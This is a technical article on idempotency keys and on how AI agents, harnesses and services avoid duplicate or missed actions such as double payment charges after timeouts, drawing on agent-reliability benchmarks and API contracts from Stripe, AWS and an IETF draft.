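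Sharma compared simple programs over five runs of each of 321 tasks. One took no irreversible action until the authoritative query returned a final status. It made exactly the right decision in 85.4% of runs, and it got the same 85.4% of tasks right in all five runs. Another, which repeatedly read the ordinary records, was right in 54.0% of runs but got only 17.4% of tasks right in all five, because its success depended on which messages happened to arrive. The first program lost money mainly when the outcome came after the shipping deadline, an average of $245.16 in those cases. No query or retry rule could then have avoided the choice between missing the deadline and acting before the outcome was known.

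Three Gemini models used the authoritative query in 99.6% of their episodes, although the instructions didn't tell them to prefer it. In 0.4% of episodes, they took an irreversible action before the outcome existed. Most agents in LIMBO were far less patient after late commits. The tasks differ in many ways, but the form of the answer may be part of the reason, since an "unknown" status is a reason to wait, whereas an empty list looks like evidence that nothing happened. Sharma's instructions also explained that a submitted payment has no outcome until the processor produces one.

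### Asking a person

The frontier models in LIMBO could not always look up whether a write had gone through. When they couldn't, and the service had executed all or part of the write, they asked the simulated operator in 87% of episodes. Mainly because they asked, they duplicated only 13% of these writes, less than half the rate for the non-idempotent writes they could look up. When they could look up a write, they usually relied on that instead of asking.

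Look-ups are still useful, because a careful agent needs them to recover from a lost acknowledgement without help. But the comparison shows that agents should treat some empty results as if they had no look-up at all.

LIMBO's operator is a more reliable source of information than many real ones. The operator sees the true outcome of every write that returned an error, always reports it truthfully, and answers after 15 minutes, when a request with a 90-second delay has already taken effect. A real colleague who only opens the same list of charges a minute later learns no more than the agent did. To learn more, the colleague would need better access, such as the service's internal logs or a contact at the payment company, or would have to wait until the request can no longer take effect.

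Li also tested an operator who never answered. The duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator answered. Silence did not seem to make agents retry more, but the test is weak because few agents asked. A team should still decide in advance what an agent does when nobody replies. For payments, the safest default is to leave the action open and say so in the final report.

Zhu and colleagues list what a person needs in order to take over. For the renewal, the agent's message could contain:

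- the original request: a $1,200 charge for one named subscription, sent at 10:00:00, without a key
- what the agent knows: the request timed out at 10:00:30, and the list of charges was empty at 10:00:35
- what remains possible: the service never executed the charge, or will still execute it
- what is left to do: extend the subscription and email the receipt, both of which depend on the charge
- what the person may do next: check the payment company's log of requests, then either approve one new charge or confirm the first
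- what the agent has already spent on the problem, such as time, fees and calls

A message that says only "The payment failed. Should I try again?" invites the person to make the same mistake as a careless agent.

### How wording and order change the choice

A safety layer can make a strong model less careful. LIMBO includes a guard that attaches keys where services accept them, checks before identical retries, blocks repeats that nobody can verify, and alerts the model to unknown outcomes. The guard raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's exactly-once success from 59% to 76%, but GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate after late commits rose from 50% to 71%.

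The guard's message told the model that the guard would check before any identical retry. Without the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 12% of late-commit episodes and retried after a check in 59%. With the guard, it asked in 3% and retried after a check in 88%. The model was therefore less likely to make the safe choice of asking and more likely to retry after a check, which often failed because the guard's check could not detect requests still in progress.

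Li attributes the change to the promise of verification. This is plausible, but Li did not test it directly. Li removed the guard's message only for the two models the guard helped most, which did not include GPT-6 Sol. A guard can avoid the risk by attaching keys without comment, or by stating that the outcome is unknown without promising to find out.

Evidence from a related problem suggests that the content of such messages strongly affects whether agents retry. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tested agents after a guard blocked a write because the underlying data had changed, in cases where no repeat was safe. Agents tried again after 48.2% of blocks when the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 26.6% when the message included the authoritative data instead, 5.2% when it also reported that a required condition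 had failed, and 1.6% when it named the condition and the observed value. A guard that blocks a payment retry could similarly return a message that the original request may still take effect, instead of a generic error.

Even the order of the options can affect a model's choice. In 768 RetryBench decisions, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 a timeout and an empty look-up, offered no key, and let them choose to retry, stop, wait or leave the outcome unresolved. They presented these options in all 24 possible orders. The models chose to retry in 648 decisions (84%) and to wait in only one. None of the retries met the rule above, but Liu and colleagues do not count them as errors because they had not told the models that a look-up could be out of date or that the original request could still take effect.

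When "retry" came first in the list, the models chose it 17 to 27 percentage points less often, depending on the model and the prompt. Most of the difference came from two of the four tasks. With one version of the prompt, GPT-5.4 retried a review comment in 1 of 12 decisions when "retry" came first and in 24 of 36 when it came later, but it always retried creating a release. Liu and colleagues don't know why. The effect is large enough that a team should not rely on putting "retry" first to make its agent safe, or assume that results from one order hold for others. The wording around keys also changed one model's choices in RetryBench.

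An agent that makes one cautious decision may still resend the request later in the episode. In another RetryBench test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, the same model duplicated 65% of late commits. The tasks and instructions differ, but an agent with up to 40 tool calls also has many more chances to resend the request. A harness can prevent this by recording the unresolved write and blocking later repeats, including ones with slightly different wording.

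### When nobody can verify the write

Some actions offer neither a key nor a look-up, such as an email sent through a service that keeps no record. The agent can then compare the expected costs of its options. Let p be the probability that the first attempt has taken effect or still will. Suppose that p is 0.7, a duplicate costs 100 and an omission costs 50:

- Retrying causes a duplicate if the first attempt worked, so it costs 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average.
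- Stopping causes an omission if the first attempt failed, so it costs 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average.
- Asking a person costs whatever the person's time and the delay are worth, provided that the person can find out what happened. It is the best option if this comes to less than 15.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the best choice changes with p:

| Probability that the first attempt works | Average cost of retrying | Average cost of stopping | Asking is best if it costs less than |
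|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| 1/3 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 45 | 10 |

Asking is most valuable when retrying and stopping cost the same, which happens here at p = 1/3, and its value rises with the stakes. In Sharma's simulation, an analyst's attention costs $18. If an omission cost a merchant the full value of an order and p were 0.7, stopping would cost about $7.50 on average for a $25 order and $1,050 for a $3,500 order, so paying for an analyst would be worthwhile only for the larger order.

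The last row of the table conflicts with the rule from RetryBench. If p is 0.1 and asking costs 20, a retry has the lowest expected cost, but the rule forbids it because a duplicate remains possible. Zhu and colleagues are equally strict. Their planner uses probabilities to choose among permitted actions, but a low probability of harm never makes a forbidden retry acceptable.

The strict rule is better for payments and messages to customers, because a team rarely knows p well and p can change suddenly. If a service that usually loses requests begins to delay them instead, an agent relying on the old estimate will duplicate every request that times out. For an internal reminder, where a second copy is only a nuisance, the person responsible for the process could reasonably allow retries based on expected cost. That person should set the costs in advance, because an agent trying to finish a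 task may underestimate the cost of a duplicate.

Asking can also cost less per request when many requests fail together. If an outage leaves it unclear whether 40 emails were sent, and an engineer can settle all of them from one server log at a cost of 200, asking costs 5 per email, compared with 15 for stopping and 70 for retrying under the original numbers.

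## How a service uses an idempotency key to act once

When a service treats a repeated request as new, retrying, stopping and asking a person all have drawbacks. If the service accepts idempotency keys, the agent can resend a request without first finding out what happened to it. Helland argues in *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* (2012) that messages between systems will sometimes arrive more than once, so the receiving application has to make repeats harmless.

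### The server's steps

Suppose the payment service in the renewal example keeps its ledger and its record of keys in one database. When a request for the $1,200 charge arrives, the service goes through these steps:

1. Read the key and identify the account that sent it. If the operation requires a key and the request has none, reject it.
2. Compute a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum of the customer, subscription and amount.
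3. Open a database transaction and insert a row with the account, key and fingerprint. The table allows each combination of account and key only once.
4. If the insert succeeds, add the charge to the ledger, store the response in the key's row, commit everything together and reply.
5. If the key already exists with a different fingerprint, return an error and change nothing.
6. If it exists with the same fingerprint and the first request has finished, return the stored response.
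7. If the first request is still running, make the repeat wait, or reject it with a "conflict" error so that the client tries again later.
8. Delete the row after a published period.

This guard works like the one in the migration that raised balances by 10%, except that it uses a key instead of the migration's name and also stores the response. The service has to commit the key and the charge together, because a crash between the two could cause a missing or double charge, as in the earlier Kafka example. *Using Atomic Transactions to Power an Idempotent API* therefore recommends one database transaction per request.

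The service includes the account in the look-up so that two clients can use the same key without interfering with each other. This also improves security, because an attacker who guesses a weak key might otherwise retrieve another client's stored response. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin warn of this risk in their current draft of the Idempotency-Key standard, which describes a similar procedure.

The fingerprint can cover the whole request or only selected fields. If it covers the whole request, the service rejects a retry in which the model has reworded the description of the charge. That prevents a duplicate, but the agent has to recognise from the error that it changed the request. If the fingerprint leaves out too much, the agent can get a misleading success. For instance, if the fingerprint omits the amount and the agent corrects $1,200 to $1,000 under the same key, the service returns the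 stored success for $1,200.

### Two copies at the same moment

A developer might write a simpler version that looks up the key, charges the card if the key is new, and then records the key. This fails when two copies of a request arrive close together, for example through redelivery:

| Time | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:40.000 | Looks up the key and finds nothing | |
| 10:00:40.005 | | Looks up the key and finds nothing |
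| 10:00:40.010 | Charges the card | |
| 10:00:40.015 | | Charges the card |
| 10:00:40.020 | Records the key | |
| 10:00:40.025 | | Tries to record the key |

Both look-ups were accurate. A uniqueness constraint would reject the last step, but by then the customer has paid twice.

Inserting the key before making the charge prevents this. As in the migration, PostgreSQL makes the second copy's insert wait for the first transaction. If that transaction commits, the service returns the stored response to the second copy. If that transaction rolls back, the second copy makes the charge.

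*Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* shows how to build this for an app that charges cards through the payment company Stripe. The app looks up the key and inserts it if it is missing. Two simultaneous requests could both find the key missing, so the app runs the look-up and insert in a serializable transaction, a mode in which PostgreSQL aborts one of two transactions that conflict like this. The app then commits a lock on the key and rejects any repeat while the lock lasts. The lock has to expire, or a crash would block the key for good. But if it expires while the original request is still running, a retry can start the same work again, so the lock should last longer than the slowest request.

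### The renewal with a key

The renewal agent now sends a key with its first request and reuses it for every retry. The customer pays once under each of the three faults that caused double charges earlier:

| Fault | What the service does with the first copy | What it does with the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Charges the card and stores the response, but the reply disappears | Finds the finished request and returns the stored success |
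| Late commit | Leaves it in a queue until 10:01:30, then finds the key already used and does not charge | Charges the card at 10:00:40 and replies to the agent |
| Redelivery | Charges the card and replies to the agent | Finds the key already used and does not charge |

In the late-commit case, the retry makes the charge. The service then treats the original request as a repeat, so it has no further effect. If the original had already been running at 10:00:40, the service would have held or rejected the retry. In the redelivery case, the key helps only if the agent sent it with the first request.

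### Proposition 2 and its conditions

Li proves that keys can provide the guarantee that checking alone could not under Proposition 1. According to Proposition 2, a client causes exactly one effect by resending a request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, provided that the service meets these conditions:

- It executes each key at most once.
- It returns the original outcome for repeats.
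- It resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

The request takes effect exactly once whether the service never executed the original, executed it and lost the reply, is still processing it, executed part of it, or received it twice. At most one copy has an effect because all copies carry the same key, and at least one does because the client keeps sending until it gets an acknowledgement. The client doesn't need to know how long a request can stay in progress.

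The condition about batches matters because a batch can stop halfway. If a service stops after sending 20 of 40 invoices, starting again from the beginning would send those 20 again, and returning a stored error would leave the other 20 unsent.

The argument also relies on an acknowledgement eventually arriving and on the service keeping every key indefinitely. Real services often don't meet these conditions. If a service stores an error and returns it for every repeat, the client may never get an acknowledgement, and if a service deletes old keys, it may execute a late repeat as a new request.

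To test the effect of keys, Li added a key parameter to every non-idempotent write in LIMBO and described it in the tools' documentation. The four models tested attached a key in 98% of episodes with a fault, without a wrapper to do it for them.

| Fault | Duplicate rate with LIMBO's original tools | Duplicate rate with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% |
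| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

After late commits, agents retried with the original key 432 times and caused no duplicates. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry. LIMBO's simulated services meet Li's conditions by design, so the results show how much agents benefit when services meet those conditions, not how reliably real services do.

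A better client could not have achieved the same result with the original tools. Li gave one wrapper access to the true outcome of every request, including those still in progress, and it acted exactly once in only 87% of episodes. Nearly all of its remaining failures occurred when a write without a key was delivered again. When an ordinary wrapper attached a key to every write, the rate was 99%.

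### What real contracts promise

Stripe has two sets of rules for idempotency keys, one for each version of its interface. *Idempotent requests* mainly describes version 1, which covers most of Stripe's operations, and *API v2 overview* describes the newer version 2.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls its idempotency keys client tokens, and the rules for using them vary by service. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* covers EC2, its virtual server service. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency* covers ECS, which runs programs in containers, and gives the most detail on RunTask, the operation that starts them.

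The table compares these with the draft that Jena, Dalal and Tishkin wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

| Contract | Scope of a key | Retention | Same key with changed parameters | Repeat after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, version 1 | One account | At least 24 hours | Error | Returns the stored error, if execution had begun |
| Stripe, version 2 | One API within one account or sandbox | 30 days | No rule in the overview | Runs the failed work again and returns a new response |
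| AWS EC2 | One Region, or one Availability Zone within it | No period given | `IdempotentParameterMismatch` error | AWS advises retrying after a 500-series error |
| AWS ECS RunTask | One cluster | 24 hours, or the task's lifetime plus one hour if that is shorter | `ConflictException` error | AWS advises retrying after a 500-series error |
| IETF draft | Set by the service, preferably combining the key with details of the client | Set and published by the service | Error 422 | Left to the service's documentation |

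Version 1 of Stripe's API stores errors, which can leave an agent unsure whether its action took effect. Suppose Stripe charges the card and then has an internal error. The agent gets a 500 error, and every repeat with the same key returns that stored error. The repeats don't charge the card again, but the agent can't tell from them whether the customer paid. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises clients to treat the outcome as unknown and not to send a new key until they have determined the outcome another way, such as by looking up the charge.

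An early look-up can mislead the agent here too, because Stripe tries to repair failed operations after an incident and may create the missing objects then. The stored error stays the same even if the object now exists. Stripe recommends that clients put their own identifier in an object's metadata so they can match a late object to their records. A harness can also check for the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`, which marks a response as a replay.

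Stripe does not store errors that occur before execution begins, such as a rate limit or an invalid parameter. If a client gets a 409 error because a request is still running, it should wait and retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second charge.

An EC2 token prevents duplicate launches only within the same Availability Zone. If an agent's request to launch a server in one zone times out and it tries another zone with the same token, AWS launches a server in each zone. To avoid the duplicate, the retry needs to name the same zone as the original request.

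AWS's contracts also differ in what a successful repeat returns. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, part of AWS's general design guidance, recommends returning the original response even if the system has since changed. EC2 may instead return updated information, such as a server's current status. If a colleague has refunded the $1,200 since the first request, a service that returns the original response could still report "charge succeeded", so an agent that needs the current status should query it separately.

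"Making retries safe with idempotent APIs," by AWS engineer Malcolm Featonby, explains that Amazon prefers a unique identifier, or token, from the caller because a customer may really want two identical servers. AWS announced the article in *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2021), and the passage is quoted on Hypothesis, a web annotation service. A service that receives the identifier can also use it to label whatever it creates, so the customer can find it later. This makes a good read-back, because the agent can search for the result of one particular request instead of anything that looks similar.

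The IETF draft is still far from a finished standard. The working group released its first version in July 2021, according to IETF's *I-D Action* (2021). Version 07 expired in April 2026. Version 08 followed on 22 October 2026 and will expire on 25 April 2027 unless the group replaces or publishes it. The wording on how a service should answer a repeat of a finished request is new and, according to the draft, "still open for discussion".

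Services also put the key in different places. The draft lists PayPal's `PayPal-Request-Id` header and Square's `idempotency_key` field in the request body. It warns that a client cannot assume a service will respect an `Idempotency-Key` header without knowing in advance that it does. A service that ignores the header may return an ordinary success, so a team should test a repeated key before relying on it.

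### When the key expires first

A key protects a retry only while the service stores it. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes for its subscription-billing service. If a renewal agent asks a person about a timeout and gets permission to retry 45 minutes later, the original key no longer prevents a duplicate renewal. The headline lifetime of an ECS token is 24 hours, but the token for a task that runs for five minutes lasts only 65 minutes.

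The service has to keep the key for longer than the client keeps retrying. Let T be the time from the first request to the last retry, and Δ the longest time a request can stay in progress. The last retry may execute as late as T + Δ after the first request, so the service should keep the key for at least that long. If it deletes a key after exactly 24 hours, a retry sent after 23 hours and 50 minutes and delayed by 20 minutes can charge the customer again.

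Stripe tells clients of version 1 to stop retrying 24 hours after the original request if the outcome is still unknown. After that, they should find out what happened, through Stripe's support team if necessary, rather than retry with the old key or a new one. Stripe guarantees to keep a key for only 24 hours, so a cautious client would stop somewhat earlier.

RIFL, a system that Lee, Park and colleagues described in 2015, gives each remote call an identifier and stores a durable record of the call's result together with the change it made. The server can delete a record once the client reports that it has received the result, so RIFL does not rely on a fixed period alone. If a client disappears, the server keeps its records until the client's lease, a registration that the client must keep renewing, runs out. When data moves to another server, the records move with it, so the new server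 can still recognise a repeated call.

### Effects beyond the key's transaction

A service may call another company's API while it handles a request. The guide to Stripe-like keys describes a ride-booking app that, for each booking, creates a ride record, charges the customer through Stripe and emails a receipt. The app's database transaction can't include the charge or the email, so the app saves its progress in stages called recovery points, and a retry continues from the last one saved.

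Suppose the app crashes after Stripe has charged the card but before the app saves the recovery point `charge_created`. The retry resumes from `ride_created` and requests the charge again. The key that the passenger's phone sent to the app can prevent a second charge only if the app passes it to Stripe. AWS recommends passing the key to every downstream service. If the app makes two different requests to the same service, such as charges for a fare and a deposit, each needs its own key that stays the same across retries, such as the original key plus the step's name. Otherwise, the service may reject the second request as a changed version of the first.

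The receipt doesn't have to be sent immediately, so the guide recommends adding an email job to the database in the same transaction as the other changes. A background program sends the email later. The job exists only if those changes commit, but the program can still crash after sending the email and before marking the job as done. It may then send the receipt again, unless the mail service also accepts idempotency keys.

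The same problem can occur within one company if it stores keys and effects in different databases. A post on the AWS Compute Blog describes functions that perform several operations and save the key only at the end. If the first operation succeeds and a later one fails, the function never saves the key, and the next attempt repeats the first operation. The post recommends placing a lock as soon as the request arrives.

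A lock stops copies of a request from running at the same time, but it doesn't show whether an effect happened before a crash. If the lock expires and the service runs the request again, it may duplicate the effect. If the lock never expires, the service may never finish the request.

Deleting the key's record after an error carries a similar risk. According to AWS's documentation, Powertools, a toolkit for AWS's Lambda functions, deletes the record when a request fails. The client can then try again with the same key, which is convenient if the function failed before changing anything. But if the function charged a card and then failed to write a log entry, the next attempt charges the card again. The function can prevent that by sending the payment company a key of its own that stays the same across attempts. If the payment company doesn't accept keys, the service, like an agent after an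 unclear failure, has to find out what happened to the charge before it runs the request again.

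## Giving each intended action one key that survives retries

An idempotency key prevents a retry from repeating an action only if the retry carries the same key as the first attempt. Ordinary software usually meets this condition because it builds a request once and resends it. *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), a post on the software blog tianpan.co, argues that the whole design depends on the unwritten assumption that a retry sends the same request. When a model receives an error, it writes a new tool call instead, and the key may change along with the wording.

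The wording can also change if the harness's request to the language model fails, because the model may produce a different tool call when the harness retries. An earlier post by tianpan.co (2026) warns that an agent can issue a refund twice this way. That can happen only if the harness runs both tool calls, for instance because it had already started the first when the connection broke.

### Who can create the key

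| Who creates the key | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as an argument of the tool call | The model has decided what the action is for | It may omit the key, change it on a retry or lose it with its context |
| The harness, when it runs the call | Every call passes through the harness, which can save keys in a database | Two identical calls look the same to it, whether the second is a retry or a new action |
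| A workflow, meaning code that fixes the steps in advance | Each step has a stable name | It has no step for an action that the model adds on its own |
| The application that receives the user's request | It can recognise a request that arrives twice | One request may call for several actions |

Whoever creates the key can pick a random one and save it, or compute one from the action. A computed key doesn't have to be saved because the harness can compute it again. The harness runs the action's details through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code and gives the same code whenever the details are the same.

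Published methods for creating these keys differ. Sah and colleagues hash the task ID, tool name and arguments. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends using the workflow ID, task type and request body. A small library, *agentidemp*, derives its keys from the content alone. Bhayani's *Idempotency is a must-have for reliable AI agent operations* (2026) instead has the caller generate one unique key for each logical operation and tie it to the user's intent.

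### Three ways to get the wrong key

**The agent rewords an email.** An agent emails a customer with the subject "Your renewal receipt", gets a timeout, and tries again with the subject "Receipt for your renewal". The arguments differ, so a key hashed from them also differs, and the mail service accepts the second email as new. Lowercasing the text and removing extra spaces before hashing would not make the keys match. The harness could hash only the recipient and the type of email, but then a receipt for a different purchase by the same customer would get the same key.

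A user might want two identical things, such as two $20 gift cards for Ana. The agent makes two calls with the same arguments, and both get the same key. The service treats the second call as a repeat and returns the stored reply from the first, so the agent receives two success messages but Ana receives only one card. A careful agent might notice that both replies contain the same card number. Sah and colleagues state that their formula assumes identical calls within one task represent the same action. AWS's formula gives the same wrong result if both cards belong to one workflow.

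Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues make each key by hashing the agent's identifier, the type of action, the arguments and a time bucket, which is the current time rounded down to a fixed interval. The bucket lets the agent repeat an identical action later under a new key, but it can also give a retry a new key. They don't specify the interval. If it is five minutes, and an agent charges a card at 10:04:50 and retries at 10:05:20, the first attempt falls in the 10:00 bucket and the retry in the 10:05 bucket. The keys differ, so the customer can pay twice.

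If first attempts are spread evenly over time, a retry after d seconds crosses the boundary of a bucket w seconds wide with probability d/w, for d up to w. With a five-minute bucket, a retry after 30 seconds gets a new key 30/300, or 10%, of the time. A retry sent after waiting 15 minutes for a person to answer always gets a new key. The bucket doesn't reliably separate the gift cards either, since two orders placed a minute apart share a key 80% of the time. With an hour-long bucket, under 1% of 30-second retries get a new key, but two orders a minute apart share a key about 98% of the time.

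The wrapper that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested avoids this problem within its own retry loop, because it computes the key once and passes it with every attempt. The key can change if the wrapper gives up and the model calls the tool again. It can also change if another agent takes over the task, because the formula includes the agent's identifier.

AWS calls a stable key the most important detail to get right. It warns against using random identifiers generated on retry, or timestamps, because both give the retry a new key. Its own formula for the key works well when fixed code builds the request body, but not when a model rewrites the body for each attempt.

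No formula that uses only the arguments can handle both the email and the gift cards, because the two emails need one key despite their different arguments, and the two gift cards need separate keys despite their identical arguments. The number of keys depends on how many actions somebody intended, so the harness has to record that before the first attempt.

### Recording the intention before the first attempt

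A harness can do this as follows:

1. When the model decides on an action, create a record with a label, the complete request and a random key.
2. Save the record in a database outside the model's context, before sending anything.
3. Send the saved request with the saved key.
4. After an unclear failure, if the action is still wanted and the key is still valid, resend the saved request with the same key. Do not send a new version written by the model.
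5. Close the record when the outcome is settled, whether by a success message, a definite refusal, a conclusive check or a person's decision.
6. Until then, do not create a second key for the same intention.

The harness has to save the whole request because a service may reject a reworded request sent under the original key. If the model tries to correct the amount of a charge after a timeout, the correction has to wait until the outcome of the first charge is known. After a definite refusal, such as an error for an invalid amount, the harness can close the record and open another with the corrected amount and a new key.

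For the gift cards, the harness creates two records before it orders anything:

| Label | Saved request | Key | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-88/card-1 | $20 gift card for Ana | K1 | Unknown, after a timeout |
| R-88/card-2 | $20 gift card for Ana | K2 | Not sent yet |

The table below compares this design with the others, assuming that the mail, gift-card and payment services all accept keys.

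| How the harness gets the key | Reworded email | Two identical gift cards | Identical charge, retried after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random key for every call | Customer gets two emails | Ana gets both cards | Customer can pay twice |
| Hash of the arguments | Customer gets two emails | Ana gets one card | Customer pays once |
| Hash of the arguments and a five-minute bucket | Customer gets two emails | Ana gets one card if both orders share a bucket | Customer can pay twice in 10% of cases |
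| Key saved with the intention | Customer gets one email, with the original wording | Ana gets both cards | Customer pays once |

The harness must still work out which action a new call from the model belongs to. If the order for card 1 times out and the model calls the gift-card tool again, the harness can't tell from the arguments whether the model is retrying card 1 or ordering card 2. It can require the model to include a label in every call. It can also offer a separate retry tool that takes only a label, so the model doesn't rewrite the request. If a call arrives without a label while a similar action is unsettled, the harness should hold the call and ask the model which action it belongs to. A wrong answer still causes a duplicate or an omission, so for expensive actions the harness should ask the user instead.

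A record made by the harness also doesn't help if the same user request starts two runs of the agent, since each run would create its own records and keys. The application can prevent this by giving the request an identifier when the user begins to write it. If the user presses Send twice because the screen seems frozen, both copies carry the same identifier, and the harness can use it to look up the first copy's records when it handles the second. If the application created an identifier at each press instead, it would treat the copies as separate requests. The application still has no way to determine whether a user who asks for a gift card on Monday and again on Tuesday wants one card or two.

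A similar problem occurs when one agent delegates work to others. Two sub-agents might each decide to email the customer a receipt, each using its own valid key. AWS recommends passing the parent workflow's key, or a key derived from it, to every sub-agent. If both sub-agents derive their key from the parent's key and the step name "receipt", the mail service receives the same key twice and sends only one email. Assigning the receipt to a single sub-agent is simpler.

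AWS also recommends a store of results. Before running an operation, the agent checks the store for a saved success and returns it if it finds one. Otherwise it runs the operation and saves the result. This avoids repeating work when a finished step runs again, but if the acknowledgement of a charge is lost, the store has no result for it and the agent charges again. The agent has to save an entry before it sends the request, and treat an entry without a result as an unclear failure. Passing the key on to the outside service, which AWS also recommends, prevents the double charge.

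### What happened when agents had keys

When Li added a key parameter to every non-idempotent write, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Li repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal harness and the three production ones. The model's duplicate rate fell from about 36% to 0% in all four, even without a guard to attach the keys.

The remaining duplicates show why the first attempt matters. Li examined the cases in which an agent resent a write that was still in progress:

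| Keys on the two attempts | Resent writes | Share that caused a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Same key on both | 432 | 0% |
| No key on the first attempt | 56 | 68% |
| A different key on the retry | 2 | 100% |

One way the agents changed a key was to add "-retry1" to the end, which is a natural way to label a second attempt but defeats the purpose of the key. Much more often, they left the key off the first attempt. This happened in 56 of the 490 writes (about 11%), even though agents attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault. The 98% probably includes episodes where an agent added a key only when it retried, which is too late because the service has no earlier key to match it with.

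Li's guard attached missing keys automatically, but agents still duplicated 7% of late commits with it, compared with 9% without it. The remaining duplicates may occur because the guard adds a key to the first attempt and the model then writes its own key for the retry, so the two attempts carry different keys. Li suggests that a harness should pin one key to each intention and replace any key the model supplies on a retry. The experiments did not include such a harness, but the result for the 432 writes is a good reason to expect it to work with services that honour keys.

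In UndoBench, Sah and colleagues had the client attach a computed key to every call that changes something, but only three of the twelve services in the main experiment used it. On those three, agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. Recovery rose from 40% with naive retry to 100% for subscription renewals, and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. All 436 trials with duplicates came from the six services that had no key support or other protection. Across all twelve services, the keys reduced the duplicate rate only from 53.33% to 45.42%.

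Sah and colleagues then added key support to all twelve services and tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. They measured conditional recovery, the success rate among trials in which the agent could do the task without a fault.

| Method | Conditional recovery after a lost acknowledgement |
|---|---|
| Naive retry | 21.48% |
| Keys from the client, where three services honoured them | 33.20% |
| Keys honoured by all twelve services | 97.24% |

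With full support, the agents produced no duplicates in 960 trials. They failed in 21 of the 762 trials that counted towards conditional recovery, but not because of the keys. In 17, the hosted model returned an error or invalid response before any tool call. In the other four, the model produced invalid output after the service had correctly suppressed the repeat.

These numbers are strong evidence that a key is of little use until the service honours it, but weaker evidence for computing keys from arguments. A reworded retry would have had a new key and caused a duplicate, so rewording was evidently not a problem in these workflows. A call to renew a subscription contains little more than the subscription number and an amount, so a model has little to reword, unlike in an email. The benchmark also assumes that nobody wants the same action twice in one task, so the gift-card failure could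 not occur in it.

Sah and colleagues also tested client keys on four workflows, none of which honoured them. When a fault occurred partway through a change, the keys led to recovery in none of 315 trials. Because the workflows didn't honour keys, this result doesn't show what a service with resumable operations could have achieved.

### When the model has to choose between keys

A model that handles keys itself may pick the wrong one. A tool log or an example in its context could contain the key of another operation, and Liu and colleagues tested this situation in RetryBench. The prompt described a timeout, gave the original key and explained the service's rules in full, including that different keys don't protect each other. In most versions, it also displayed a second, invalid key. The wording of that one line had a large effect on GPT-5.6 Luna:

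| Label on the invalid key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the invalid key | Left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key shown | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the original key in all 40 decisions under every label.

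The label "Candidate recovery key" sounds like a suggestion, so Luna may have treated it as an instruction. The row for the unrelated key is harder to explain. Luna never used that key, but its presence made the model hesitate in almost half of the decisions, even though a safe retry was available. A benchmark that counted only duplicates would score the two labels with "key string" equally, because neither led to duplicates.

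With three more phrasings of each kind of label, Luna used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the label mentioned a recovery key, 113 of 120 when the label was neutral, and 93 of 120 when the key was labeled as unrelated. Across both sets, Luna retried without protection 48 times, each time using the invalid key it was shown rather than making one up.

The experiment covers four software tasks with phrasings that Liu and colleagues chose, and the models ran with reasoning switched off. It shows that a model can misuse a key even when given the rules and the right answer, but it doesn't estimate how often a stray key misleads agents in practice. A harness can remove this risk by keeping keys out of the model's context, since the model doesn't need to read them.

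### Where the responsibility belongs

*IdempotencyBench* (Gopnal Swamy, 2026), as Li describes it, argues that exactly-once behaviour comes from the system that executes an agent's actions rather than from prompting. Its results come from scripted agents, which follow fixed rules instead of using a language model. Tests with these agents can show that a key fails when it changes between attempts, but not how often a real model changes it. Li's 58 resent writes in which the first key was missing or changed provide some evidence of how often that happens.

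Li finds that the model matters most where a look-up can establish what happened, while the tool contract matters most for late commits and redelivery, where it accounts for 81% of the explained variation in duplicates. The harness accounts for 3% or less in either case.

A harness could still help despite that last figure, because Li's short tasks gave the model little chance to forget its own key. In Zheng and colleagues' bank test, the restored agents invented new reference numbers, and the bank paid twice. A reference number saved by the harness would have survived the restore.

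A stronger objection is that a harness can't make up for a service without keys. With LIMBO's original tools, Li's guard hardly changed GPT-5.6 Sol's duplicate rate, which was between 31% and 37% in the four harnesses.

The evidence therefore supports the view that a team choosing between two payment companies gains more from picking the one that honours keys than from using a stronger model, at least for faults that a look-up can't settle. But the service can't detect when two requests with different keys were meant as one action, or when two requests with the same key were meant as two gift cards. The model or the user has to decide how many actions are intended, and the harness is the best place to save that decision, because it can keep a database and every call passes through it. This doesn't take much code, as Li's guard has fewer than 200 lines.

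Prompting has a smaller role, but when the model has to write the keys, it is worth telling the model to send a key with the first attempt and reuse that key on retries.

### Keys in agent protocols

Li proposes a standard key argument for the Model Context Protocol, which would let a harness find the key field on any server. Without one, each server names its own field, such as `idempotency_key` or a reference number, and a team has to tell the harness which argument is the key for each tool.

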